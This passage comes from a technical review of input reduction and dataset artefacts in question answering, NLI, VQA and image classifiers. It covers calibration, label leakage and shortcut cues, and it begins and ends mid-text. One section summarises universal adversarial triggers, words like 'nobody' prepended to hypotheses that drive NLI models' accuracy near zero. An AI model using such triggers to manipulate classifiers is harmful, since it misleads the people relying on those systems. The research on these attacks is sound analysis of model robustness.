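| Natural Questions | Web searches | 9.17 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia enthusiasts | 15.68 | 2.33 | 1.80 |
| SearchQA | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 17.43 | 1.81 | 1.05 |

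(Six more datasets, for which they trained no models, brought the number of evaluation sets to twelve. They used all twelve to test a remedy for confidence on fragments.)

Fragments from DrQA, the older model without this pretraining, averaged 2.04 tokens on SQuAD, so pretraining barely lengthened them. Pretraining also didn't lower BERT's confidence on fragments, which was higher than its confidence on the full question in 85% of the SQuAD cases. People found the exact answer for 32% of BERT's fragments and 26% of XLNet's, compared with 17% of random fragments and 82.3% of full questions.

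One SQuAD question is "What's the name of the United Kingdom's sole remaining news cinema?" BERT answers "Classic", and gives the same answer when the question is cut to the single word "news", with its confidence falling only from 0.57 to 0.51. The passage describes the Classic as the country's last surviving news cinema, so "news" points to the right sentence, although Longpre and colleagues call the fragment nonsensical.

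If fragments were an accident of training, two copies of a model that differ only in their random starting point should produce fragments with different words. Longpre and colleagues tested this with a version of Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words two fragments share by the total number of words across them, counting each shared word once and repeats within a fragment separately. "What news" and "news cinema" share one word out of three, so their similarity is 33%. Fragments from copies of the same model had an average similarity of 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random fragments. Between different types of model, the similarity was 26% to 32%.

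Changing the training data had a similar effect to changing the type of model. BERT models trained on the other five datasets reduced SQuAD questions to fragments that were on average 35% similar to the SQuAD-trained model's fragments, compared with about 13% for random fragments.

The most important test was whether a model trained on one dataset could answer fragments produced by a model trained on another. Averaged over all 30 pairings of different datasets, BERT's F1 score was 49.5 on full questions, 33.4 on fragments and 17.5 on random fragments. Longpre and colleagues calculated that the fragments closed 46.6% of the gap between random fragments and full questions. The model trained on NewsQA transferred best to SQuAD, scoring 61.3 on SQuAD's fragments and 78.2 on its full questions.

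Longpre and colleagues find no evidence for any of the three causes. They suggest that the fragments may instead relate, at least in part, to "useful and transferable signals" that people cannot interpret.

### What the transfer results leave open

The results count against a lack of pretraining as the main cause, but they are less convincing evidence against poor calibration. Longpre and colleagues expected pretrained models to leave longer fragments because earlier studies had found these models better calibrated, even on unfamiliar kinds of example. However, a model can be well calibrated on complete examples from a new source and still be overconfident when most of a question is missing. BERT was more confident on 85% of the fragments, as we would expect if it were overconfident, although input reduction itself favours such fragments.

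The argument against dataset bias depends on different datasets having different biases. If a model had learned only the habits of SQuAD's crowd workers, it should do badly on fragments of trivia questions. But all six datasets have the same format, and the versions that Longpre and colleagues used contain only questions with an answer in the passage, so a shortcut that works for one may work for all of them.

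Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, give examples of shortcuts like this. They trained BERT on complete questions from five datasets, four of which also appear in the other study. They then tested it with only the first word of each question or with no question at all. They also wrote a simple rule that requires no training on these datasets. If a question begins with "who", the rule picks the first person named in the passage. For "when" it picks the first date, for "where" the first place, and for "what" the first organisation, event or work of art. The table shows F1 scores.

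| Dataset | BERT, full question | BERT, first word | BERT, no question | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 |

The 49.5 for SQuAD 2.0 is misleading. It includes unanswerable questions, for which a model earns full marks by giving no answer, and Sen and Saffari say these questions account for most of the rise from 22.8 to 49.5.

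The rule's score is about 40% or more of BERT's full score on every dataset except NewsQA. A model that had learned a similar rule from one dataset would therefore get many answers right on another, even if "who" were the only word left in the question. Whether this counts as an artefact depends partly on how the term is defined. "Who" does indicate that the answer is a person, but it gives no reason to choose the first person in the passage over the second.

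Sen and Saffari also found that more of their models answered a question correctly when more of its words occurred in the passage. When a question had no answer, however, fewer models recognised this if the overlap was high. Matching words between question and passage is therefore useful across datasets, but it is still a shortcut that leads models to answer unanswerable questions. The "news" fragment could work in the same way. A signal that transfers between datasets is not specific to one of them, but a model may still be wrong to rely on it.

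### How often the passage is enough

According to Longpre and colleagues, the most common reduced question in SQuAD is the empty string, accounting for 40% of cases. If so, the model would need only the passage in those cases, and the fragment would contain no signal that people could miss.

This figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Each random fragment has the same length as the corresponding reduced question, so the two must match whenever a question is reduced to nothing. Yet only 0.9% to 1.8% of random fragments exactly matched the reduced questions, though the researchers may have left the empty ones out of that comparison. SQuAD also has several questions for most passages, usually with different answers. Without a question, a model must give the same answer to all of them, so only a minority could be reduced to nothing.

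Training without useful questions gives a better idea of how often the passage alone is enough. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, paired each SQuAD passage and answer with a randomly chosen question, so the question was no help, and trained QANet on the result. It found the exact answer 10.9% of the time, compared with 70.7% when trained with the right questions. Its F1 score was 14.8, compared with 79.1.

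The passage alone predicts the answer much better in some other datasets. In Who-did-What, a model has to choose the person's name missing from a sentence, from an average of 3.5 options. Kaushik and Lipton's passage-only model scored 52.2%, compared with 67.0% for their full-input model. Passage-only accuracy was over 80% on four of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short stories and questions generated from templates. Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed" by comparison.

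On SQuAD, then, the words left in a fragment must usually contribute something. SearchQA shows that they don't always contribute anything that another model can use. XLNet trained on SQuAD scored 15.1 on SearchQA's full questions, 7.3 on random fragments and 6.4 on the fragments from input reduction. The version trained on HotpotQA also did worse on SearchQA's reduced questions than on random fragments, at 9.1 and 14.0. (The column labels in the paper's appendix appear to be out of order. These figures assume that SearchQA's column is the one in which the SearchQA-trained model scores the same on full and reduced questions, as input reduction guarantees.)

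### Training new networks on a twentieth of each image

Carter and colleagues note that Feng and colleagues did not examine whether the patterns behind their models' answers were a statistical property of the dataset. They tested this for images by masking the pixels least important to a trained classifier one by one until 5% remained, a procedure much like input reduction. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, such as ships, birds and aeroplanes. Each image has 1,024 pixels, so about 51 were left.

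The original classifiers were about as accurate on these pixels as on the full images, and slightly more confident. Four people who saw 100 of the reduced images identified 19.2% of them, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. When half the pixels remained, they identified 68.2%.

Carter and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch on the reduced training images and tested them on reduced test images, which makes the experiment a kind of partial-input baseline. Overconfidence in the original classifier cannot directly explain a new network's accuracy, because the new network can learn only from the remaining pixels. The table gives accuracies in per cent for three types of network.

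| Network | Trained and tested on full images | On the 5% chosen by a classifier | On a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 92.60 | 53.66 |

The result was similar on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A network called Inception v3 scored 77.2% on full images, and new copies scored 71.4% when trained and tested on a chosen 10% of the pixels.

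Carter and colleagues conclude that both benchmarks contain valid statistical signals that people don't notice. Some of their ImageNet examples make sense once you know the label. The pixels that are enough for a model to predict "pizza" mostly show the plate and the table, those for "giant panda" include bamboo, and those for "traffic light" are in the sky. Plates and bamboo help to identify these photographs, but a model that relies on them could fail on photographs taken elsewhere. On this view, the third explanation is close to the dataset explanation, because the hidden signal is a kind of artefact.

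### How the choice of pixels can give away the label

In an ordinary partial-input baseline, researchers apply the same rule, such as "delete the premise", to every example. Here, a trained classifier used each complete image to select the pixels that supported its own answer. The choice of pixels may therefore reveal that answer, regardless of what the pixels show.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case. It examines explanation methods that train two networks together, one to select the important pixels and another to classify the image from those pixels alone. With one such method, L2X, the second network identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. One pixel reveals almost nothing about a digit's shape, but its position can work as a code. The first network recognises the digit and selects, say, a pixel in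 the top corner for every 3 and one near the bottom for every 7, and the second network learns the code. Jethani and colleagues prove that, if the image determines the label, one pixel is enough whenever there are at least as many pixels as classes.

Carter and colleagues trained their networks separately, so training did not reward the first for developing a code for the labels. However, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that labels can leak even without joint training. They used standard methods to mark the pixels that mattered most to a CIFAR-10 classifier, then trained a new network on the masks alone, which show where the marked pixels are but not their colours. With masks from one of the methods, the new network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

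Rong and colleagues describe the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the image after masking, then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The left side is everything a new network could learn about the class from the masked image. On the right, the first term is what the image adds once the mask is known, the second is what the mask reveals by itself, and the third is what the mask would still add once the masked image is known.

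Suppose a classifier has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a plain background, and the mask hides the object. The remaining pixels show only background, so the first term is zero. But the position of the hole reveals the class, so the second term is one bit. The third term is zero because the hole is visible in the masked image. A new network could therefore score 100% without seeing any part of the object.

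The third term is always zero when the mask is visible in the image, as it is when every hidden pixel has the same colour. Carter and colleagues filled their hidden pixels with a single colour. Rong and colleagues recommend filling each hidden pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the mask much harder to detect. Researchers still use this method, for instance in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026).

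Another of Carter and colleagues' experiments suggests that labels did leak in their study. They trained each type of network on pixels chosen by a different type:

| Pixels chosen by | New network | Accuracy on chosen pixels (%) | The new network's usual accuracy on full images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ResNet20 | 94.88 | 92.52 |
| ResNet18 | VGG16 | 94.88 | 93.69 |
| ResNet20 | ResNet18 | 92.53 | 95.17 |
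| ResNet20 | VGG16 | 92.47 | 93.69 |
| VGG16 | ResNet18 | 92.57 | 95.17 |
| VGG16 | ResNet20 | 92.05 | 92.52 |

Carter and colleagues take these results as evidence that the pixels contain a signal that any type of network can use. But the accuracies depend much more on which network was used to select the pixels than on which was trained on them. With pixels selected using ResNet18, ResNet20 scored over two points higher than it does with complete images. Removing 95% of an image cannot add information about what it shows, so the most likely reason for the gain is that the selected pixels reveal the prediction of ResNet18, the more accurate classifier.

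Random pixels do not have this problem, since nothing about the image affects which ones remain. Networks trained on a random 5% of CIFAR-10 pixels scored between 50% and 54%, about five times the rate for guessing. On ImageNet, Inception v3 scored 64.5% with a random 10% of the pixels, only seven points less than with the chosen 10%. These results are the better evidence that scattered pixels contain real information about an image. People appear to struggle to use this information, since they identified only 19.2% of the reduced images even with the chosen pixels. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the networks had trained on thousands of masked images, while the four participants received no examples to learn from.

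Jethani and colleagues propose a test that could separate the two sources of accuracy. Researchers would train a network on random selections of pixels, so that it cannot learn a code, and then test it on the chosen pixels. Any accuracy above chance would have to come from what the pixels show.

The same objection would apply to retraining on reduced questions or hypotheses. Deleting a word leaves no visible gap, but a trained model still determines which word remains. If that model tended to reduce contradictions to colour words and entailments to "are", a new model could learn this pattern and recover the first model's labels. Longpre and colleagues' transfer test avoids this problem because their second model had trained only on complete questions, so it could not have learned such a pattern from the fragments.

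### Whether a second model gives the same answer

Testing one model's fragments on a second model, without retraining it, shows whether the two had already learned to respond to the same things. The results for words and pixels are very different. In SNLI, Feng and colleagues found that a second network gave reduced examples the same label as the first in 81.3% of cases. In CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues took the pixels chosen by one ResNet18, which classified them with 94.8% accuracy, and gave them to three other networks trained on full images. VGG16 scored 27.5%, ResNet20 scored 29.2%, and another ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting point, scored 25.8%.

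SNLI has three labels and CIFAR-10 has ten, so chance agreement is more likely in SNLI. After adjusting for this, the second SNLI network's agreement was about 72% of the way from chance to 100%, while the image networks' accuracy was only about 18% to 21% of the way.

Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many patterns and that each network relies on its own selection of them. Label leakage could also explain why the chosen pixels work so well after retraining and so poorly without it, because only a network trained on the reduced images can learn how another network's pixel choices correspond to labels. A third possibility is that the original classifier is overconfident on its chosen pixels in ways that other networks are not.

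The high agreement in SNLI is harder to attribute to the quirks of one network. Part of it may come from the premise, which both networks received in full, whereas the image networks received only the chosen pixels. A word also carries more meaning than a pixel, and common words appear thousands of times in the data used to train every SNLI network.

Both networks were trained on SNLI, so they may agree because they learned a useful fact about language or because they learned one of the dataset's artefacts. Testing the reduced hypotheses on a model trained on NLI data without those artefacts would help to tell which. MultiNLI would be a poor choice of training data, since its crowd workers followed the same method and had some of the same habits.

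## How much confidence can a prior or an artefact account for?

As the "sleeping" example showed, a pattern in the training data can account for a model's confidence only up to the pattern's reliability. Comparing the confidence with that limit can therefore help separate overconfidence from the other two explanations.

### A yardstick for fragments

Call the fragment r and the part of the example that stays whole c. In NLI, c is the premise, and in VQA it is the photograph. Some share of the training examples that contain r and have a similar c also have the answer y. Write this share as p(y | r, c). As in the example of the white plates, a model that can't tell these examples apart minimises its loss by giving y a probability equal to the share. If f(y | r, c) is the model's actual confidence, then

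excess = f(y | r, c) − p(y | r, c).

A prior or an artefact can account for the share, and any positive excess is overconfidence.

A model's accuracy on reduced inputs can overstate the share of its confidence that a prior or artefact accounts for. Suppose that 500 hypotheses contain "guitar" and follow a premise about a guitarist, and that 200 of them are contradictions. Input reduction cuts 20 of the 500 down to "guitar", all with the answer "contradiction", and 18 of these answers are correct, so a confidence of 0.9 looks perfectly calibrated. But the model chose its answers when it still had the full hypotheses. Given only the premise and the word "guitar", the probability of a contradiction is 40%, so the excess confidence is 0.5.

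The next table applies the yardstick to three kinds of fragment. All the numbers are invented.

| What remains | Similar examples | With the model's answer | Share | Confidence | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An artefact word: a hypothesis cut to "nobody" | 1,000 | 990 | 0.99 | 0.97 | −0.02 |
| No artefact word, but a passage that gives the answer away: a question cut to "type" | 50 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
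| Neither: a hypothesis cut to "the" | 90,000 | 30,600 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The artefact accounts for all of the model's confidence in its answer to "nobody", even though a person would find the fragment absurd. For "the", guessing would give a confidence of one third, and almost none of the model's confidence above that has a basis in the data.

Basaj, Rychalska and colleagues (2018) report a real example of the "type" case in *How much should you ask?*. They deleted words from SQuAD questions and gave the shortened questions to DrQA, the model that Feng and colleagues also used. When they cut "What type of rock is found at the Grand Canyon?" to "type", DrQA still answered "sedimentary". They point out that SQuAD passages are short and cover one topic, so a passage about the canyon's rocks probably mentions only one type of anything.

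An SNLI premise cannot reveal the label like this, because each premise is paired with a hypothesis for every label. The evidence must come from the words remaining in the hypothesis, or from how they relate to the premise.

Feng and colleagues' model labelled the hypothesis "dancing" a contradiction with a confidence of 0.706, although the premise also contains "dancing". Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailments and 0.2% of its other examples have hypotheses made up only of words from the premise, so about 96% of such hypotheses are entailments. If we treat "dancing" as a complete hypothesis of this kind, the data justify a confidence in contradiction of at most about 0.04, far below the model's 0.706.

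This estimate depends on what counts as a similar example. Most hypotheses that use only the premise's words are longer than one word. If we instead count every hypothesis that contains "dancing" after a premise about dancing, we include those that add a false detail, so the share of contradictions will be higher. This broader count suits the dataset explanation better, because a model can learn an association with a word from every sentence that contains it.

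### Whether the question or the photograph determines the answer

In VQA, a model with a strong language prior neglects the photograph and depends on the question, which is the part that input reduction shortens. A model that relied only on the question should keep its answer as long as the words that carry the prior remain. This fits fragments such as "are" and "color" but not "flower?".

A model that also uses the photograph can justify more confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 training questions mention a flower and 50 of them have the answer "yellow". The word alone justifies a confidence of 0.05. If 100 of the questions are about photographs of yellow flowers, and 45 of these have the answer "yellow", the word and the photograph together justify 0.45. The model's confidence of 0.819 exceeds both figures, but the excess falls from 0.77 to 0.37. The pattern that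 accounts for this reduction is not a language prior, because it depends on what the photograph shows.

It therefore matters which half of the example the models were using, and two studies reached opposite conclusions. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh gave three models the photograph with longer and longer beginnings of each question. This table shows what happened halfway through the question:

| Model | Questions with the final answer already | Accuracy, half the question | Accuracy, full question |
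|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 40% | 37% | 54% |
| Hierarchical Co-attention | 49% | 42% | 57% |
| MCB | 45% | 40% | 60% |

The basic model sometimes needed only half of a question to reach its final answer. For "What type of surface is the man standing on?", it gave "umbrellas", "shadow" and "kite" after the first three words, then settled on "grass" after "surface". In other cases it settled on an answer before the subject of the question appeared. For "How many different directions are the benches facing?", it answered "2" after "How many" and never changed it.

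In another test, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh deleted one part of speech at a time. Deleting question words such as "what" and "how" changed the most answers, as you would expect if the models relied on priors tied to the type of question. They also replaced either the photograph or the question with an average over many examples. Restoring the real question changed about 40% more answers than restoring the real photograph, and they concluded that the models rely largely on the question. They also found that models often give the same answer to a question regardless of the photograph, which supports this conclusion.

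Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, concluded that a VQA model was "largely reliant on the image". They tested Kazemi and Elqursh's design, the one in the flower example, which had an accuracy of 61.1% on full questions. They used gradients to identify the words that most often mattered most to its answers, then deleted all other words from every question. The model kept more than half of its original accuracy when "color" was the only word left in any question, and 44.3% of it when no words were left.

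These are percentages of the original accuracy, so 44.3% means an actual accuracy of about 27% (44.3% of 61.1%). Always answering "yes" scores 29.66% according to Agrawal and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, and 29.88% in *Open-Ended Visual Question-Answering* (2016). The model given a photograph and no question therefore did slightly worse than a rule that uses neither. The scores come from different portions of the dataset, so a gap of two or three points means little, but they still provide no evidence that the model was getting its answers from the photograph.

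Other models scored similarly without the question. The basic model in the prefix experiment scored 24% with the photograph alone. When the VQA dataset was introduced, a network trained only on images scored 28.13%. It scored 64.01% on yes/no questions and less than 4% on "other" questions, so nearly all its correct answers were "yes" or "no".

The result for "color" is also less surprising than it sounds. Half of 61.1% is 30.6%, about the accuracy of always answering "yes". Only about 9% of questions begin with "What color", so deleting every word except "color" leaves most questions empty. Suppose the model gets none of these colour questions right when they are empty and 40% right when it receives "color". Its overall accuracy would rise by 0.09 × 40, or 3.6 points, from 27.1% to 30.7%. That would exceed 30.6% without any improvement on the other 91% of questions.

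Mudrakarta and colleagues also replaced the subject of each question with an unrelated noun, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". Among questions that the model had answered correctly, it gave the same answer 75.6% of the time. This shows that the model often ignores the subject, but not whether it relies on the photograph or the rest of the question, since neither changed. For example, the model answered "very" to "How symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" and again when "spherical" replaced "symmetrical". "Very" could be its usual response to "how" followed by an adjective, but the researchers would have had to change the photograph as well to test this.

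Another of their experiments suggests that the model does not rely heavily on the photograph. Adding "in not a lot of words" to the start of each question cut accuracy from 61.1% to 35.5%, although the phrase doesn't change what the question asks. Adding "tell me" cut it only to 51.3%. The first phrase contains words similar to those the model uses to identify the type of question. If the photograph largely determined the answer, adding that phrase should not have lowered accuracy so much.

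Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that generic words such as "how" and "many" indicate the type of answer required, and that the model then selects from a few answers of that type that suit the photograph. This explanation fits the results of both studies better than reliance on the photograph alone. It also means that a fair baseline for a reduced VQA question has to take the photograph into account, even for a model with strong language priors.

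### How the search inflates confidence

Because input reduction selects fragments that keep the model confident, it can find them often even when they are uncommon. An eight-word question contains 28 two-word fragments. Suppose that a model is confident in its original answer on only 10% of them. If the fragments behave independently, a thorough search would find at least one confident two-word fragment for 1 − 0.9²⁸, or about 95%, of such questions.

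Input reduction does not try every fragment, and fragments that share a word are not independent, so the real effect could be smaller. To measure it, researchers need the model's confidence on random fragments of the same length. Feng and colleagues made such fragments and showed them to crowd workers, but did not report their models' confidence on them.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* provides some evidence on how much the choice of fragment matters. Hase, Xie and Bansal tested BERT on SNLI with fragments that kept 5% to 50% of the words, and measured how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell under each method of choosing the words. Unlike input reduction, these methods removed words from the premise as well as the hypothesis.

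They did this for normally trained models and for models also trained on random fragments, where they added a copy of each training example with most of its words hidden and its label unchanged. The table gives the average fall in confidence in percentage points, and a negative number means confidence rose.

| How the words were chosen | Normal training | Training with random fragments |
|---|---|---|
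| Best of about 1,000 random selections | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| Guided search (parallel local search) | −1.7 | 14.2 |
| LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| Raw gradients | 59.4 | 63.4 |

With normal training, confidence rose slightly on the best random selections and fell by 59.4 points on the words with the highest raw gradients. Since confidence cannot start above 100%, average confidence on the high-gradient words was at most about 41%, not far above the one third expected from guessing. Both sets of fragments came from the same models and examples and had the same lengths, so a model can be very confident on some fragments of an example and close to guessing on others. Trying many random selections also worked almost as well as guided search, so finding fragments that keep a model confident takes no special insight into the model.

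The model in the second column trains on random fragments with their labels, so it can learn how well each fragment predicts the label, and its confidence should be closer to the justified share. On the best random selections, its confidence fell by 15.4 points, whereas the normal model's rose by 1.5. The difference of about 17 points is a rough estimate of the normal model's excess confidence. But most of the confidence remained after this training, which suggests that many of the selected fragments did predict the label.

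The 17-point estimate could be too high or too low. Hase and colleagues searched for the best fragments separately for each kind of model, so the two figures come from different fragments. The retrained models may also be overconfident, especially on fragments chosen because they produce high confidence, in which case 17 points is too low. Some fragments keep half the words of both sentences, so the estimate may not apply when the hypothesis is cut to one word and the premise is left complete.

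SNLI was also unusual, since training with fragments changed this measure by less than five points on the other five datasets in the study. On one of those five, confidence on the selected fragments held up slightly better after the training. Four of the five have long documents, and the researchers never removed words from the accompanying questions. Even 5% of a 340-word document is 17 words, which may be enough to justify a confident answer.

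### The comparison that is missing

No study seems to have compared a model's confidence on individual reduced inputs with the share of similar examples that have the same answer. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, came close. They argue that in a proper test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label, and they looked for words in SNLI that do. For a word that occurs n times and has a share p̂ of its occurrences with one label, they calculated

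z = (p̂ − 1/3) / √((1/3 × 2/3) / n).

A large z means the difference from one third is unlikely to be due to chance. A word that occurs 3,000 times, 40% of them with one label, has a z of 7.7, while one that occurs 20 times, 60% of them with one label, has a z of only 2.5. The highest values therefore often belong to common words that favour a label only slightly, such as "for" and "to", which are associated with neutral.

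Gardner and colleagues then gave single words to ALBERT, a pretrained transformer fine-tuned on SNLI, leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The average probability the model gave the label was higher for the high-z words by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. So the model had learned associations between single words and labels, as the dataset explanation predicts, and they affected its answers even when one word was its only input.

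These differences don't show whether the model was overconfident. Average probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80 would be far too high for words that favour a label only slightly, yet they differ by the same amount as 0.45 and 0.30. Gardner and colleagues calculated each word's share for each label and obtained the model's probability for the same words. Comparing these word by word would have shown how far the model's probability exceeded the share for one-word inputs, though still without a premise.

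Simple counting will not work for longer fragments with the premise or photograph intact, because most combinations occur only once. Jethani and colleagues train a separate network on random selections of features, and a network of this kind could estimate the share instead. They hide half the features on average, and prove that an ideal network trained this way gives the true probability of each label for any set of visible features. To apply this to input reduction, researchers would hide words only in the question or hypothesis, and would need to hide more than half of them on average. If each word of a seven-word hypothesis has an even chance of staying, only 5.5% of the training fragments will contain exactly one word.

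The missing comparison would then take three steps:

1. Reduce each question or hypothesis, and make a random fragment of the same length.
2. Record the original model's confidence in its original answer for both fragments.
3. Use the separately trained network to estimate how often that answer is correct given each fragment and the intact part of the example.

If priors, artefacts or signals that people cannot see account for the confidence, the figures from the second and third steps should roughly match. The comparison cannot separate these sources, because each makes the fragment a real predictor of the answer within the dataset. If the model is overconfident on fragments in general, its confidence should exceed the estimates for both random and reduced fragments. An excess only on reduced fragments would mean that input reduction had picked out the model's occasional errors. Even a model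 whose confidence is right on average is too confident about some fragments, and input reduction is likely to find them.

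## Do models given the whole input still rely on the artefact?

An artefact can explain a model's confident answer to a fragment of the input only if the model has learned to use that artefact. A partial-input baseline cannot show whether a full-input model has learned this, so researchers have tested full-input models directly. They either add or remove a cue, or keep the cue and change the rest of the example.

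### Adding and removing single words

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for words that change a model's label when placed at the start of any SNLI hypothesis. Their search begins by putting "the" in front of every hypothesis in a batch. It then uses gradients to estimate which word would do most to make the model predict a chosen label, swaps that word in, and repeats on further batches. They ran the search on two models, ESIM and Decomposable Attention (DA), and tested the words on a third, a version of DA with pretrained ELMo embeddings. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

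| Correct label | Word added | ESIM | DA | DA with ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | None | 89.49 | 89.46 | 90.88 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Neutral | None | 84.62 | 79.71 | 83.04 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53 | 8.45 | 13.61 |
| Neutral | sleeping | 6.06 | 15.84 | 28.86 |
| Contradiction | None | 86.31 | 84.80 | 85.17 |
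| Contradiction | joyously | 73.31 | 70.93 | 60.67 |

Many of the words are known artefacts, and "nobody" has the highest PMI of all with contradiction. Wallace and colleagues also added words with a high PMI with contradiction without running the search. DA's accuracy on entailment examples fell to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked".

The result for "tv" is stronger evidence than the result for "no", because adding "no" can change what a hypothesis means. For example, "dogs are outside" becomes "no dogs are outside", which contradicts a premise about dogs outdoors. Adding "tv" doesn't change the meaning in this way, yet it lowered accuracy slightly more. The model must have given the association between "tv" and contradiction more weight than the content of both sentences.

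The search mostly failed to turn other labels into entailment. Wallace and colleagues suspect the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and one fixed word cannot increase the overlap in every example.

An added word shows what a cue can do, but not how often cues matter in sentences that workers actually wrote. The 2018 study that tested temperature scaling on heatmaps provides some evidence on this. In it, Wallace and colleagues measured a word's importance by how much support the training data give to a prediction with and without the word:

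1. Run every training example through the trained network and store its representation, a list of numbers, at each layer.
2. For a new example, find the 75 training examples with the most similar representations at each layer.
3. Calculate the share of these neighbours that have the predicted label. This share is called conformity.
4. Delete a word and repeat the second and third steps. The fall in conformity is the word's importance.

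Suppose 72 of 75 neighbours at one layer are contradictions, and deleting "sleeping" reduces that number to 45. Conformity falls from 0.96 to 0.60, so the word's importance is 0.36.

Wallace and colleagues applied this to an LSTM model trained on SNLI. They took hypotheses containing known artefacts and ranked the words in each from most to least important, once by conformity and once by the model's confidence. These are some of the average ranks, where 1 means that the word always came first:

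| Label | Word | Rank by conformity | Rank by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | nobody | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Contradiction | sleeping | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| Contradiction | no | 2.53 | 5.74 |
| Neutral | tall | 1.09 | 2.61 |
| Entailment | animal | 2.00 | 4.73 |
| Entailment | outside | 4.08 | 4.80 |

"Nobody" was the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction. Relying on it helps the model predict labels in the training data, where Román Jaimes found that "nobody has" and "nobody is" occur only in contradictions.

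The ranks by confidence matter more for input reduction, which deletes words according to their effect on confidence. SNLI hypotheses average 7.5 words, so a word of average importance would rank about fourth. The words "no", "animal" and "outside" rank no higher than that by confidence, so input reduction would often delete them early. The fragments it leaves are therefore not simply the artefacts in each hypothesis. However, leave-one-out can underrate a word when other words in the sentence support the same label.

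Wallace and colleagues take the higher ranks under conformity as a sign that conformity better reveals what a model has learned. But conformity could also pick out words typical of a label even when the model's answer hardly depends on them.

### Cues that require both sentences

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support this shortcut and 261 contradict it. About half of the contradicting examples have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care", so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

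McCoy and colleagues used templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs, called HANS, and designed half of them so that the shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment, but mostly scored below 10% when it was not, although guessing between HANS's two labels would give 50%. Crowd workers scored 75% and 77% on the two halves, so sentence difficulty does not explain the models' one-sided errors.

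BERT scored 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object. Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data largely fixed the problem, which suggests that the models could use word order but that MultiNLI contained too few examples that required it.

This shortcut cannot explain why the model in the input reduction study labelled the fragment "dancing" a contradiction even though the word is in the premise.

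A hypothesis-only baseline cannot detect word overlap because it never sees the premise. In the 2019 paper that hid labels in code words, Feng and colleagues also looked for cues in SNLI that such a baseline would miss. They trained BERT on each hypothesis plus only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.10% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. A model given the full premise scored 88.28%, so adding the noun closed about a quarter of the gap between hypothesis-only and full-premise accuracy.

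One newly solved hypothesis was "The young boy is crying", with the extra noun "camera". The model changed its answer from entailment to contradiction, which is correct because the premise describes a boy smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues call the cue an artefact because "camera" seems useless to people. The cue could also be an example of the third explanation, since people tend to smile at cameras.

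Cues like this can survive input reduction because it leaves the premise whole. If "crying" is the only word left in the hypothesis, the model can still combine it with "camera" in the premise. Hypothesis-only accuracy therefore understates how much dataset patterns can support an answer to a reduced hypothesis.

### Changing the premise while the cue stays

Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether a full-input model follows the premise when the premise conflicts with a cue in the hypothesis. They chose test examples that either a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a classifier using only words and short phrases could solve. They then rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged.

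One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl was walking an ox in a green field, so the label was contradiction. In the new premise, an ox carried her through the Sahara, which changed the label to entailment. One of the researchers wrote the edits and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement was substantial.

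They edited 300 SNLI examples in this way, 50 for each change of label. The full-input RoBERTa, which scored 0.91 on the ordinary test set, had these accuracies on the edited examples:

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
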